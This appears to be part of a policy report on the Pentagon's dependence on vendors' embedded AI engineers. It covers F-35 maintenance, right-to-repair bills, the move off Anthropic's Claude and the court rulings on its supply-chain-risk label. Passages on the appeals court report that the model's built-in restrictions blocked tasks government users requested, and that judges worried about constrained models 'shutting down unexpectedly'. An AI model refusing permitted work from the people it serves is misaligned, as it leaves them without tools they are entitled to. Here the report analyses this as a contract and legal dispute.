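The evidence that existing skills fade comes mainly from ground vehicles. Army officials told GAO that experienced staff had left because depot work fell, which opened gaps in needed skills (Military Times, 2025). The work fell because the Army cut funding for overhauls, not because representatives took it over, but the finding still shows that skills fade without practice, whatever the cause. The U.S. Army's *Army Maintenance Shortfalls* links skill loss and dependence on contractors more directly, listing a loss of trained maintainers alongside a reliance on maintenance contracts.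 It also warns that commanders will have no contractors to call in some future wars.

The contract is hard to end by the time the military wants to take the work back. The services must take over management of F-35 maintenance by October 2027. In 2023 GAO found that the Pentagon had not decided which tasks it wanted to take over or identified the data it would need to do them. Government depots were working much like Lockheed Martin's subcontractors. They could handle 44 of the 68 planned types of component repair, and disputes over data had delayed some of the rest until about 2028.

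GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) found limited progress three years later. In 2014 GAO had asked the Pentagon to list the data rights it held, the data it still needed and the cost. The Pentagon agreed but has not fully done so. Without the data, mechanics still needed contractors for some corrosion repairs. A new plan to improve the fleet's condition will need about $13.7 billion more than the services had expected to spend through 2031, and it does not address the data problem.

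The contractors also had weak incentives to improve. From 2020 to 2023, the programme paid them performance fees even when aircraft fell short of the services' requirements. The Pentagon's inspector general and its contract-management agency have found related problems with spare parts. Contractors' procedures let their own staff transfer government-owned material, which the reviewers saw as a potential conflict of interest.

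Between 2021 and 2025, the share of time that US F-35s could fly at least one type of mission fell from 67% to 44%, and the share of time they could fly every type fell from 38% to 25%. GAO blames missing data, parts shortages, corrosion, late software and years of low spending on maintenance, but does not estimate how much each contributed. Heavy use of the manufacturer's staff did not keep the aircraft ready, though we can't infer from the decline how a military workforce with full data would have done.

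### The fight over the right to repair

Many members of Congress want the military to have a "right to repair", or access to the data it needs to fix its own equipment. Roll Call's *Contractor curbs on repair data causing Marines ‘significant’ issues* (2026) reported examples that General Bradford Gering, the Marine Corps's second-ranking officer, had sent to Senator Elizabeth Warren. A control panel in an amphibious vehicle costs $3,040.88 to replace, and the repair takes about eight months under the contract. With access to an original part, a trained Marine could do it in about four hours. Marines also designed an antenna mast that costs $10 and takes 10 hours to make, while the manufacturer's could cost up to $5,644.37 and take more than seven months to arrive.

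The general was answering a senator who sponsors the repair legislation, so these are probably among the most striking cases. They also leave out some of what the repairs required, such as the time Marines spent on design and testing. Even so, a wait of several months for a four-hour repair is hard to defend.

Opponents reply that missing parts matter more than missing data. The Lexington Institute's *Beware the Pentagon’s “Right to Repair” Crusade* notes that a shortage of parts accounted for 70% of the readiness shortfall in the Bradley, an armoured infantry vehicle. The paper draws on the same GAO work as GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025), which found that five of six Army combat vehicles missed their readiness goals in every year reviewed. But Forecast International's *The U.S. Armed Services Have a Vehicle Serviceability Problem on Their Hands* (2025) points out that officials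 reported shortages of both parts and data for all 18 vehicles in the study. A shortage of data can also cause a shortage of parts, because the military can't ask another company to make a part without drawings.

Opponents also say the law is already generous to the government. ITIF (2025), a technology-policy think tank, observes that even when a company pays for all the development, the government gets "limited rights" in the data the company delivers, including permission to share it with outsiders for emergency repairs. These rights help only if the contract required the company to deliver the data, which is where the F-35 programme went wrong.

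Both chambers of Congress passed versions of repair rights in 2025, and the White House supported the idea, but negotiators removed it from the final defence policy bill that December, Fox News reported. Sponsors tried again in 2026, and in June the House Armed Services Committee adopted an amendment that would give the Pentagon "government purpose rights" by default, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The government could then use the data and share it with other companies for government work, but not for commercial use.

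Under the House text, a contractor that wanted tighter limits would need "clear and convincing evidence" that it was entitled to them, according to IPO's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY2027 NDAA with Military Right-To-Repair Provisions*. Mike Rogers, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, objected that this would give the government too much control over technology that companies developed with their own money. War on the Rocks reported that the Senate committee's version has the same default but a narrower scope.

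POGO (2026) reports that the House passed its bill 216 to 212 on 22 July, but the Senate's bill did not reach the floor. Newsroom America's *House Shelves Hegseth Impeachment as 'Right to Repair' Fight Looms Over NDAA* (2026) reported that industry groups were still attacking the repair provisions in mid-November, as negotiations over the final bill continued.

The House default would cover "any technical data, computer software" and software documentation delivered under Pentagon contracts. The Senate's would apply to "noncommercial products", according to Defense Daily. A model that a company also sells to the public would probably count as commercial and fall outside the Senate version. Claude Gov is harder to classify because Anthropic adapted it for government. Both versions concern what a company delivers, so a vendor that doesn't deliver its classifiers and test results might not have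 to share them under either one.

### When a representative is the better choice

The military often has good reasons to hire the manufacturer's technicians. It may have nobody with the right skills, or it may face a limit on troop numbers, as it did in Bosnia and Kosovo. These representatives can also train soldiers and call the engineers who designed the equipment. BAE Systems, a defence manufacturer, claims in its marketing leaflet *Field Service Representatives* that its technicians raise readiness by 20–40% on average. The leaflet doesn't explain the calculation, so the figure is poor evidence of the size of the benefit.

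Some equipment is too rare to justify a military specialist. Suppose the Army owns 12 copies of a new sensor, and each needs 20 hours of expert attention three times a year. That is 720 hours of work, less than half of one person's year. But the Army might need three trained soldiers to always have one available, because soldiers change posts, go on courses and take leave. A visiting technician who also serves other customers would cost less and get more practice.

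New equipment also changes quickly, and the manufacturer may redesign it before a soldier finishes the course on an early version. Relying on the vendor makes sense at first, but an office needs a date for reviewing the arrangement. Without one, nobody has to ask whether the equipment is still too new for the military to maintain.

The Army has tried to rely less on field service representatives. According to Defense Daily's *Army Aims To Reduce Reliance On Field Service Reps*, Lieutenant General Robert Ashley, then the Army's intelligence chief, argued that units could deploy faster and with fewer support staff if soldiers did more of their own set-up and maintenance. Representative Pat Harrigan, who co-sponsored the House repair amendment, gives a similar reason in his office's *Congressman Pat Harrigan Secures Military Right to Repair in Final FY27 NDAA* (2026), warning that forces may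 have limited access to contractors in a long, distant war. An AI engineer might be just as hard to reach, and a damaged communications link could rule out remote help too.

### What replaces manuals and spare parts

An office that uses an AI model needs information rather than spare parts, and the vendor's engineer may be the only person who has it. The table matches this information, roughly, with its nearest equivalent in ordinary equipment.

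| AI item | Nearest equivalent | What an agency can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The machine and its design drawings | Run the model without the vendor, and perhaps retrain it |
| Fine-tuning records: the examples and settings used in further training | Factory build records | Repeat the adaptation on another model |
| Prompts, including standing instructions | Operating manual and control settings | Rebuild the office's tool on another model |
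| Test sets | Diagnostic equipment | Check whether a repair or a replacement works |
| Evaluation results | Inspection and fault history | Know what the model gets wrong and whether a new version is better |

A model's weights may be less useful to an agency than drawings are to a mechanic, because nobody can read weights the way a mechanic reads a drawing to check a worn part. To correct a fault by retraining, an agency would also need skilled staff, computing power and the developer's permission.

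The other four items are cheaper to keep and more useful when an office changes supplier. The agency can write its own test sets and require engineers to leave their prompts and fine-tuning records on a government system. It can also state in the contract that the government may reuse those prompts and records with a competitor's model.

The closest equivalent to the F-35's part numbers may be the small tricks an engineer learns on the job. For example, an engineer might discover that a model stops skipping long cables if the system feeds them in shorter pieces. If the engineer makes the change without writing down why, the office will have to call the engineer again when the fault returns. Keeping a short written record of each repair would prevent this and take little effort.

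### Where the comparison with the F-35 fails

The Pentagon expects to fly the F-35 until 2088, but it may use a version of an AI model for only a few months. Detailed knowledge of one model therefore loses value quickly, which weakens the case both for training a military specialist in it and for signing a long contract for a vendor's engineer. The ability to test models and to describe an office's needs precisely remains useful when the model changes, and government staff can learn to do both.

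Models are also much easier to replace than fighter jets. Only one company makes the F-35, and a squadron can't quickly switch to another fighter. Several companies sell models that accept the same documents and follow instructions in plain English. A replacement model will have different faults, and some prompts will need rewriting, but the office won't have to rebuild its facilities or retrain its staff.

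When a model is easy to replace, an office can overlook its dependence on other suppliers. Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* cited a defence official who said a key reason Claude reached classified networks first was that it was the easiest model to deploy on AWS, the Pentagon's biggest cloud supplier. Users of the Maven Smart System reach their models through Palantir. An office can change models there without much trouble but still be unable to leave Palantir, because its applications and data connections are on Palantir's platform. For many offices, the hardest engineer to replace may therefore be one who works for the platform company.

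### The move away from Anthropic

The Pentagon's decision to drop Anthropic, after a dispute over limits on military use, was an unplanned test of its dependence on the vendor. In late February 2026, Claude was the only frontier model on the classified networks. People familiar with the dispute told Defense One that the military could need three months or longer to regain access to a tool that powerful on those networks, and twelve months or longer to replace the capability.

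They expected most of the delay to come from the work surrounding the model. Operators would have to reconfigure its input data and re-examine how they shared data with the intelligence agencies, which also used Claude widely. They would then have to check that the replacement behaved as the military expected. The Pentagon was reportedly still asking its commands how much they used Anthropic's products, so it did not have a full list of what it would have to move.

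On 10 September, the Pentagon's Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% had moved, as Vincent reported. He said the Maven and Palantir work had moved months earlier and the rest would follow by the end of the month. The migration was therefore still unfinished about six and a half months after 27 February, the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic to accept its terms. That duration falls between the two estimates.

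Michael's figure is rough. He did not explain whether he was counting systems, users or tasks, and the last 10% may include the hardest cases. He had also pushed for the change and had reason to present it as a success. He said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster, but he gave no test results, and an office could finish migrating on schedule and still make more mistakes afterwards.

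Even with those doubts, the contrast with the F-35 is large. The Pentagon moved most of its classified AI work in under seven months, but after twelve years it has not finished listing the data it needs for the aircraft. Michael said that relying solely on one model was a mistake, whether or not there had been a dispute. Other frontier developers were ready to supply replacements, and OpenAI agreed to supply one on the day of the deadline.

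The migration provides much less evidence about dependence on embedded engineers. At most of the Pentagon, Anthropic only supplied the model, and other companies and government staff looked after it on site. The known exception is the NSA, which reportedly hosted Anthropic's engineers and kept using the company's model. This fits the idea that embedded staff make a supplier harder to drop, but the agency also needed a model that ran on its older chips.

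### Measuring dependence

An agency can measure its dependence on a vendor before a dispute begins. The simplest measure is replacement time, which is how long an office would need to get its main tasks working to the same standard on another supplier's model. The invented figures below compare an unprepared office with one that keeps a second approved model on its network and maintains its own tests.

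| Task | Unprepared office | Prepared office |
|---|---|---|
| Approve and install another model | 8 weeks | Already done |
| Reconnect data and rewrite prompts | 4 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Write tests | 3 weeks | Already done |
| Run tests and correct faults | 3 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Total | 18 weeks | 4 weeks |

The prepared office has to pay for a model it may rarely use. This may not be worth the money for a team that summarises press reports, but a headquarters that depends on the tool during a war could lose far more by going 14 extra weeks without it.

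Another measure is the share of faults that government staff fix without the vendor. Suppose an office's staff fix 20 of the 80 faults recorded in its first three months, or 25%. If they fix 45 of 75 a year later, or 60%, the vendor's engineer has probably been teaching them as well as making repairs. If the share stays at 25%, the staff are getting used to the engineer's help without learning from it.

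Staff could inflate this share by recording many trivial faults or avoiding difficult ones, so the office should count serious faults separately and leave out those that only a new model can fix. It should also record how long it waits for the vendor's answer, because a single fault that takes the vendor 60 days to fix may do more harm than 40 that take an hour each.

Wei and Shu propose asking whether a mission could continue if a supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. An office could test this with a drill in which the vendor's engineers stayed away for a week and answered no questions, while government staff kept the system running and recorded everything they could not do. On another day, the office would switch to its second model or work without AI. Offices can't safely run such a drill in the middle of a war, so they should hold one beforehand and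 repeat it after each major change of model.

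## Who decides whether a model stays in use

An office that has practised working without its vendor may still not know who would decide that a model had become too unreliable to keep. Government officials hold almost all the formal authority, but the developer, the cloud company and the model's daily users often know more about how it behaves.

### Five decisions about one model

| Decision | Who has formal authority | Who knows most |
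|---|---|---|
| First authorization | A government authorizing official, and then the head of each office that adopts the model | The developer knows the training; the cloud company and Pentagon testers know the test results |
| Accepting a new version | The Pentagon for a new model; OpenAI says it updates its own classifiers | The developer knows what changed; users know which habits of the old version they rely on |
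| Responding to an incident | The head of the office, the system's security staff and the authorizing official | Users see the bad answers; the developer may recognise the cause |
| Restricting the model to certain tasks | Pentagon leaders and commanders; the vendor, where its contract allows | The developer knows the general weaknesses; the office knows what a mistake would cost |
| Withdrawal | Pentagon leaders or the president; the vendor can decline to supply the next version | Users, and whoever has to install the replacement |

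NIST's guidance reserves the role of authorizing official for government personnel, so a vendor's engineer can't hold it. The official may refuse to authorize a system, attach conditions, set an end date or later revoke the authorization. The official's review mainly covers security, so whoever wants to use the model to summarise intelligence has to judge separately whether it is suited to that task, usually with less paperwork and fewer experts.

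The decision about whether to keep using a model comes up again with each new version. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 set a goal of deploying the newest models within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time for tests built around one office's work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government did not dispute in Anthropic's lawsuit that the Pentagon controls when a new Claude model goes into use. Smaller changes may get less attention, but a new line in a model's standing instructions can alter an office's summaries as much as new weights would, and an administrator can add it in a minute.

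The best-documented withdrawal, that of Claude, began with Pentagon leaders' objections to the terms on which Anthropic supplied the model, not with a failed test. Testers could not have judged those terms for them. The district court noted that, apart from the dispute over limits on use, Anthropic had received only positive feedback from its government customers about Claude's performance. Hegseth told the company on 24 February that Claude had "exquisite capabilities". Three days later he and President Trump announced on social media that the Pentagon would stop using it. The government's lawyers cited Claude's refusal of prompts from the CDC, but Anthropic had helped to fix that fault.

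### When advice becomes the decision

US law reserves some work, known as inherently governmental functions, for government employees because it involves exercising public authority. These functions include commanding troops, directing intelligence operations and setting an agency's policy. Federal procurement rules also list accepting or rejecting a contractor's products, so an AI vendor's engineer cannot lawfully decide whether the Pentagon accepts the vendor's new model.

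The engineer may do nearly everything that leads up to that decision, such as running tests, explaining the results, drafting the approval memo and recommending an answer. A 2011 policy letter from the White House's procurement office warns agencies that a contractor's work can be so extensive, or so close to the final product, that it pre-empts the official's choice. Agencies must keep enough skilled employees to prevent this.

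Suppose an engineer recommends replacing version A with version B. The recommendation is advice if the official receiving it has test results for both versions, can keep version A, and has a colleague able to question the engineer. But if the official has only the engineer's summary and learns that the developer will stop supporting version A on Friday, the engineer has in effect made the decision, even though the official signs it. This can happen even when the engineer is scrupulously fair, because whoever chooses the test cases, sets the deadline or decides which options to mention partly determines the decision.

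If officials approve 198 of the 200 changes that engineers propose in a year, they may be reviewing carelessly, or the proposals may be good. An agency could find out which by secretly including ten proposals with deliberate flaws. If the officials approved eight of those ten, the agency would know that their review catches few flawed proposals.

### Boeing employees who made findings for the government

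The closest documented case of vendor staff making safety decisions for a government comes from aviation. Congress allows the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, to delegate some of this work to manufacturers' employees, who check that a part of the aircraft meets the rules and approve it on the FAA's behalf. The FAA used to appoint these employees one by one, and they reported directly to it. After Boeing moved to a newer system, Organization Designation Authorization, in 2009, the company chose them and they reported to its managers.

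The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft's new software, MCAS, could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, based on the reading of a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

The Transportation Department's inspector general reported that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the project's 91 certification plans to Boeing. That year Boeing revised MCAS so that it worked at low speeds and could move the aircraft's stabiliser about four times as far at once. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about the revision, but key certification engineers told the inspector general that they did not. The FAA could have rejected the revised system, but the officials best placed to do so were thinking of an earlier, milder version.

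In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and described the result as catastrophic. The Democratic majority on the House transportation committee concluded in 2020 that several Boeing employees with delegated authority had known about the session and had not told the FAA. The committee also published results from a 2016 Boeing survey of such employees, in which 39% reported undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

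An expert committee appointed by the Transportation Department concluded in January 2020 that the FAA's certification system, including delegation, was effective. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw some 1,500 Boeing employees with delegated powers, so the agency could hardly have done all the work itself.

Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in December 2020. The FAA now approves each company employee who does delegated work, assigns them advisers from its own staff and can penalise managers who interfere with them. Manufacturers must disclose more about safety-critical systems. The FAA must also check a company's assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating findings on a critical design feature.

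These reforms did not fully separate the employees from the company. In 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress reported that Boeing's new structure reduced opportunities for retaliation but still left some, particularly through decisions on pay and layoffs. In September 2025, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some final airworthiness certificates for individual aircraft, with the FAA and Boeing issuing them in alternate weeks.

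An embedded AI engineer has less formal power than these Boeing employees, because nobody has publicly delegated government findings to AI vendors' staff. The engineer's influence may be harder to see, however, because an agency that merely follows advice has no record of which decisions it has handed over and to whom, as the FAA did. MCAS also shows that officials need a plain account of what changed in each version, from someone whose pay doesn't depend on the change going through.

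### Contracts that limit lawful uses

A vendor can restrict a model's tasks by writing limits into a contract, training the model to refuse or running a classifier that blocks requests. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy challenged contractual limits by instructing officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every Pentagon contract for AI services. The government would then need only to obey the law, regardless of what the developer thought its model could safely do.

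By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon already allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. The company agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic objected to autonomous warfare mainly because it did not believe Claude could do the job reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. A government tester could check that claim, such as by measuring how often the model misidentifies a target. Anthropic's objection to surveillance was partly about reliability too, since Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. But the company also argued that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible. Tests cannot settle how much surveillance a democracy should permit. Elected officials have a better claim to decide that than a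 company does, and Congress has a better claim than the Pentagon.

OpenAI accepted a clause allowing use for all lawful purposes while claiming "full discretion" over its safety stack. These positions would conflict if a classifier blocked a request that the Pentagon's lawyers considered lawful. The Pentagon could complain that it was not getting what it had paid for, and OpenAI could reply that it had the right to set the filter. The clauses OpenAI has published do not make clear who would prevail.

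OpenAI's limit on autonomous weapons also depends partly on the government's rules. The published clause applies where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, and the Pentagon can rewrite its policy. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so a later change would not loosen the limit.

In its classified deal with the government, Google reportedly gave up any right to veto lawful operational decisions. A company in that position can still warn the customer that its model is unsuitable for a task. If the customer goes ahead anyway, the company's remaining choice may be whether to supply the next version.

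The disputed OpenAI draft on "minimal refusal rates" would have built the decision into the model's training. Even if the phrase never took effect, as OpenAI and the Pentagon both say, the draft shows a way to settle the argument without mentioning a veto. Developers and customers can argue over a contract clause for months, but a model trained not to refuse simply complies. Officials might never see a list of what it had stopped refusing.

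### The San Francisco ruling

On 3 March 2026 Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the challenge to each designation went to a different court. In San Francisco, Anthropic challenged the designation made under section 3252, a military procurement law from 2010. It also challenged Trump's order that every federal agency stop using its technology and Hegseth's order that no military contractor do business with it.

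On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin read this as covering covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly. She held that the government had breached the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand.

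Lin also examined how the Pentagon reached its judgement. Pentagon regulations called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote it instead while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He finished it one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation. On 4 March, after the designation was complete, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Hegseth had also threatened to compel the company to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act, which would have treated it as essential to national security.

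By the summer, government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model but argued that the Pentagon could not trust its maker. The district court found no articulable reason to expect sabotage. But it gave Anthropic no say over military operations and accepted that the Pentagon could choose any vendor. Under this ruling, officials may stop using a model without proving it unreliable, but they need evidence before using section 3252 to treat its maker as a potential saboteur.

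Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, filed a brief for the government in the Washington case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. The objection has some force, because a commander needs to know before an operation what a tool will refuse to do. But it is a stronger argument for choosing another supplier than for banning contractors from all business with this one. The government's own lawyers admitted that the order imposing that ban had no basis in statute.

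The government's lawyers also described the section 3252 designation as narrower than Hegseth had announced. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they told the court that a contractor could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. A contractor could even use Claude under a general licence to write software for a military system, unless the Pentagon separately told it not to.

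### The Washington ruling and the dissent

The second designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, may review that designation. The court upheld it by 2 to 1 on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

The 2018 law has a broader definition of supply-chain risk. It covers the risk that "any person", adversary or not, may sabotage a product, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to deny or disrupt its operation. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean arrange or control skilfully and "deny" to mean decline to allow, neither of which requires deceit or bad intentions. On that reading, the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why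 Anthropic does it". CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, supported Anthropic in the case and considers the reading far too broad.

The appeals court's majority noted that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks that government users requested, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the judges' concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. The judges held that the president and the defence secretary should balance such risks, and that courts should defer to their national security assessments.

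They also disagreed with Lin's view of why the Pentagon had acted. In their account, it excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term that officials considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. Because the Pentagon needed to move quickly, it could wait until after the exclusion to give Anthropic a hearing. Hegseth did not have to examine every possible use of Claude by every contractor before making what the court called "a clean break".

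Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought nearby words such as "sabotage" limited "manipulate" to deliberate subversion by deceptive means, and that Congress had not meant the law to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label, as Bot Mutiny reports.

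The two rulings conflict less on the statutes than their outcomes suggest. The majority on the Washington appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower wording of section 3252. Lin was also reviewing Trump's and Hegseth's public orders, which included language about ideology and arrogance, while the appeals court was reviewing one exclusion under one law. The courts did disagree about whether the company's public criticism had led to its punishment and how soon it deserved a hearing.

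Neither court decided whether Claude is reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The majority in Washington left that judgement to the government, and allowed the Pentagon to treat a vendor's openly stated limit as a security risk in itself. Henderson would have let the Pentagon reject the limit and buy elsewhere, but not use this law against a company for insisting on it. Her approach would make it safer for a vendor to say that its model isn't ready, which matters because the vendor often learns of a weakness first. The majority's approach gives commanders more certainty, but it may lead vendors to keep their doubts vague or share them only in private.

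The majority's reading could extend to OpenAI, because a company that runs its own classifiers can "decline to allow" requests every day. Under that reading, OpenAI's protection would depend largely on the government continuing to approve of what its classifiers block. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief for Anthropic in a personal capacity, according to Clearinghouse, evidently because they saw a common interest.

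The law may still change, because Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit in October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described different threats. The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government has also appealed Lin's preliminary order from March, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

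### An update that drops caveats

Most questions about a model's reliability will never reach a judge. In an invented example, an intelligence office uses a model to summarise field reports, many of which carry a caveat, such as a warning that a claim comes from one untested source. The model keeps the caveat in 95% of summaries. An administrator then installs the developer's replacement, which writes shorter, smoother summaries but keeps the caveat in only 75%. The office handles 60 reports with caveats a day, so the number of lost caveats rises from 3 a day to 15.

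Readers are unlikely to complain, because a summary without caveats is easier to read. On Thursday an analyst happens to open an original report and sees that the summary left out the words "single source, unconfirmed". One such error proves little, since the old version made some too. If the office compares five summaries a day with the originals, it will find at least one missing caveat on about 23% of days with the old version and 76% with the new one. After ten working days and 50 comparisons, it should have found two or three errors with the old version or 12 or 13 with the new one, a difference that is hard to miss, but only if someone has kept count.

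US intelligence standards require analysts to explain how uncertain their judgements are, so if a model drops caveats, the office would need to correct any reports it had already sent out. The vendor's engineer has a less clear duty to report the problem. A standard defence contract clause requires companies to report cyber incidents within 72 hours, but it concerns compromised systems, so dropped caveats probably don't count. The clause also may not apply to a prototype agreement. The redacted oversight section of OpenAI's contract might contain a stricter rule.

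The analyst may mention the problem to the engineer at the next desk. The engineer adds a line to the standing instructions telling the model to keep all source warnings, and the summaries improve that afternoon. Everyone in the room is satisfied, but no one records an incident. Other offices using the same version keep getting summaries that omit source warnings, and the official who approved that version never learns that the tests missed the problem.

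Analysts can stop using the tool and go back to reading the originals. The head of the office can suspend it, and an administrator can restore the old version if the office has saved it. The authorizing official can revoke the system's authorization, but if the authorization covers a whole platform, many unrelated offices would lose their tools too. A developer that handed over a sealed model can do nothing. A developer that runs its own safety stack could probably block requests, but its classifiers are designed to detect misuse and would be unlikely to flag a summary that leaves out a warning.

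Returning to the old version may not be the right answer. Suppose the old version missed 4 of every 100 important reports, while the new one misses only 1 but attaches fewer warnings. An office that tracks routine shipments might accept that tradeoff, while an office whose summaries could lead to an air strike might not. The engineer can measure both error rates and suggest repairs, but the head of the office should choose between the versions and record the reasons, because the choice depends on what the government is willing to risk.

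That choice is easier to make before the update than during an argument about it. The office could agree to restore the old version if checkers find seven or more missing caveats in the first 50 summaries they check. This rule would trigger about 98% of the time with the version described here, and about 1% of the time with a new version as good as the old one. At five checks a day, the process would take ten days, and the office would send out about 150 summaries without their caveats in that time. At 25 checks a day, it would take two days, and about 30 such summaries would go out.

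## Conflicts of interest and the movement of staff between vendors and agencies

An engineer who measures a model's error rates for an intelligence office draws a salary from the company that sells the model, and may own shares in it too. Even an honest engineer therefore has a reason to hope the error rates are low. Under US procurement law, this is an organizational conflict of interest, which exists when a contractor's other interests could bias its work or give it an unfair advantage, even if nobody has behaved badly. Officials are supposed to look for such conflicts before they award a contract, and then avoid, reduce or formally waive them.

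### Three kinds of conflict

A contractor that helps set the terms of a competition it could enter creates a conflict of interest that lawyers call "biased ground rules". Suppose an office will accept any model that scores at least 90% on a test, and it asks the vendor's embedded engineer to help write the test. The vendor's model correctly answers 96% of questions about typed reports but only 70% of questions about scanned ones. Half of the office's reports are scans, so the model would score 83% on a representative test and fail. If the engineer writes 90 questions about typed reports and 10 about scans, the model scores about 93% and passes. It also beats a competitor's model that scores 90% on both kinds of report and would serve the office better. The engineer may have chosen mostly typed reports simply because they were easier to collect.

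Unequal access to information arises when a contractor learns something non-public in one job that helps it win another. An engineer in a planning meeting might hear when the office intends to change suppliers, what it can afford, or how a competitor's model performed in trials, all of which would be useful to the engineer's colleagues in sales. Ordinary familiarity with a customer doesn't count as a conflict, because every contractor gains some by doing the work. With embedded staff, it is hard to tell where ordinary familiarity ends and a conflict begins. Some of the advantage is also deliberate, since the Pentagon's 2025 agreements allow four developers to receive its plans for adopting AI.

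A contractor has impaired objectivity when its work requires it to judge its own product or a competitor's. For example, an office might ask a vendor's engineer whether the model or the analyst caused a missed warning, and whether another company's model would have caught it. The vendor can deal with unequal access to information by forbidding the engineer to talk to its sales team, but this doesn't fix impaired objectivity, because the engineer still works for the company whose product is being judged.

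### The rules after the rewrite

The conflict rules come from subpart 9.5 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs most federal purchases. They had hardly changed since the 1960s, according to *FAR Council Issues Proposed OCI FAR Rule*, an early 2025 briefing by the law firm Steptoe. Much of the practical guidance comes from decisions on protests by losing bidders.

The FAR Council, the group of agencies that writes the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), proposed new conflict-of-interest rules in 2011 and withdrew them ten years later. A December 2022 law gave the council 18 months to modernise the rules, and it published a draft in January 2025, about seven months late. The draft would move the rules from the part of the FAR on contractors' qualifications to a new subpart, 3.12, in the part on improper business practices (Federal Register, 2025). It also contains new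 definitions, examples and standard contract clauses (Prince, Ramish and colleagues, *Preventing the Fox from Guarding the Henhouse*, 2025).

The 2011 draft would have let an agency accept a risk of impaired objectivity without a formal waiver. Inside Government Contracts' *The Proposed FAR Rule on OCIs* (2025) lists this among the earlier provisions that foreshadowed the new proposal. Such a provision would make it easier for an office with no other expert to use a vendor's embedded AI engineer as a tester. But a waiver requires a senior official to approve the conflict in writing, so skipping it would also remove a chance for someone outside the office to object.

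The government is rewriting the whole FAR to shorten it. Agencies received model text in 2025, and the FAR Council started formal rulemaking in June 2026 with the first four of 12 planned proposals, according to *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026). One of the four covers Part 3, where the new conflict rules are supposed to go. Schwabe's *FAR Council Finalizes Revisions to Parts 3, 17, 27, and 45* reports that the 2025 rewrite of that part did not adopt them and that the council said it would deal with them separately. On 20 July 2026, four senators, two from each party, complained that the rule was still unfinished two years after the deadline and asked the White House's procurement office for a timetable (Peters, Grassley and colleagues, 2026). The older principles therefore still apply to ordinary contracts.

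The rewritten Part 3 does address some individual employees. If a contractor's staff help an agency with purchasing, the contractor must prohibit them from using non-public information for personal gain and have each of them sign a non-disclosure agreement. An engineer who scores competing bids might be covered, but one who adjusts prompts probably isn't, even if the adjustments determine which model looks better.

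The conflict rules largely do not cover prototype agreements. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) points out that the Pentagon's 2025 deals with AI developers were other transaction agreements. The standard contracting regulations, including subpart 9.5, do not apply to such agreements. Officials can write similar terms into an agreement, but the government has redacted so much of the published paperwork that outsiders can't tell whether they did.

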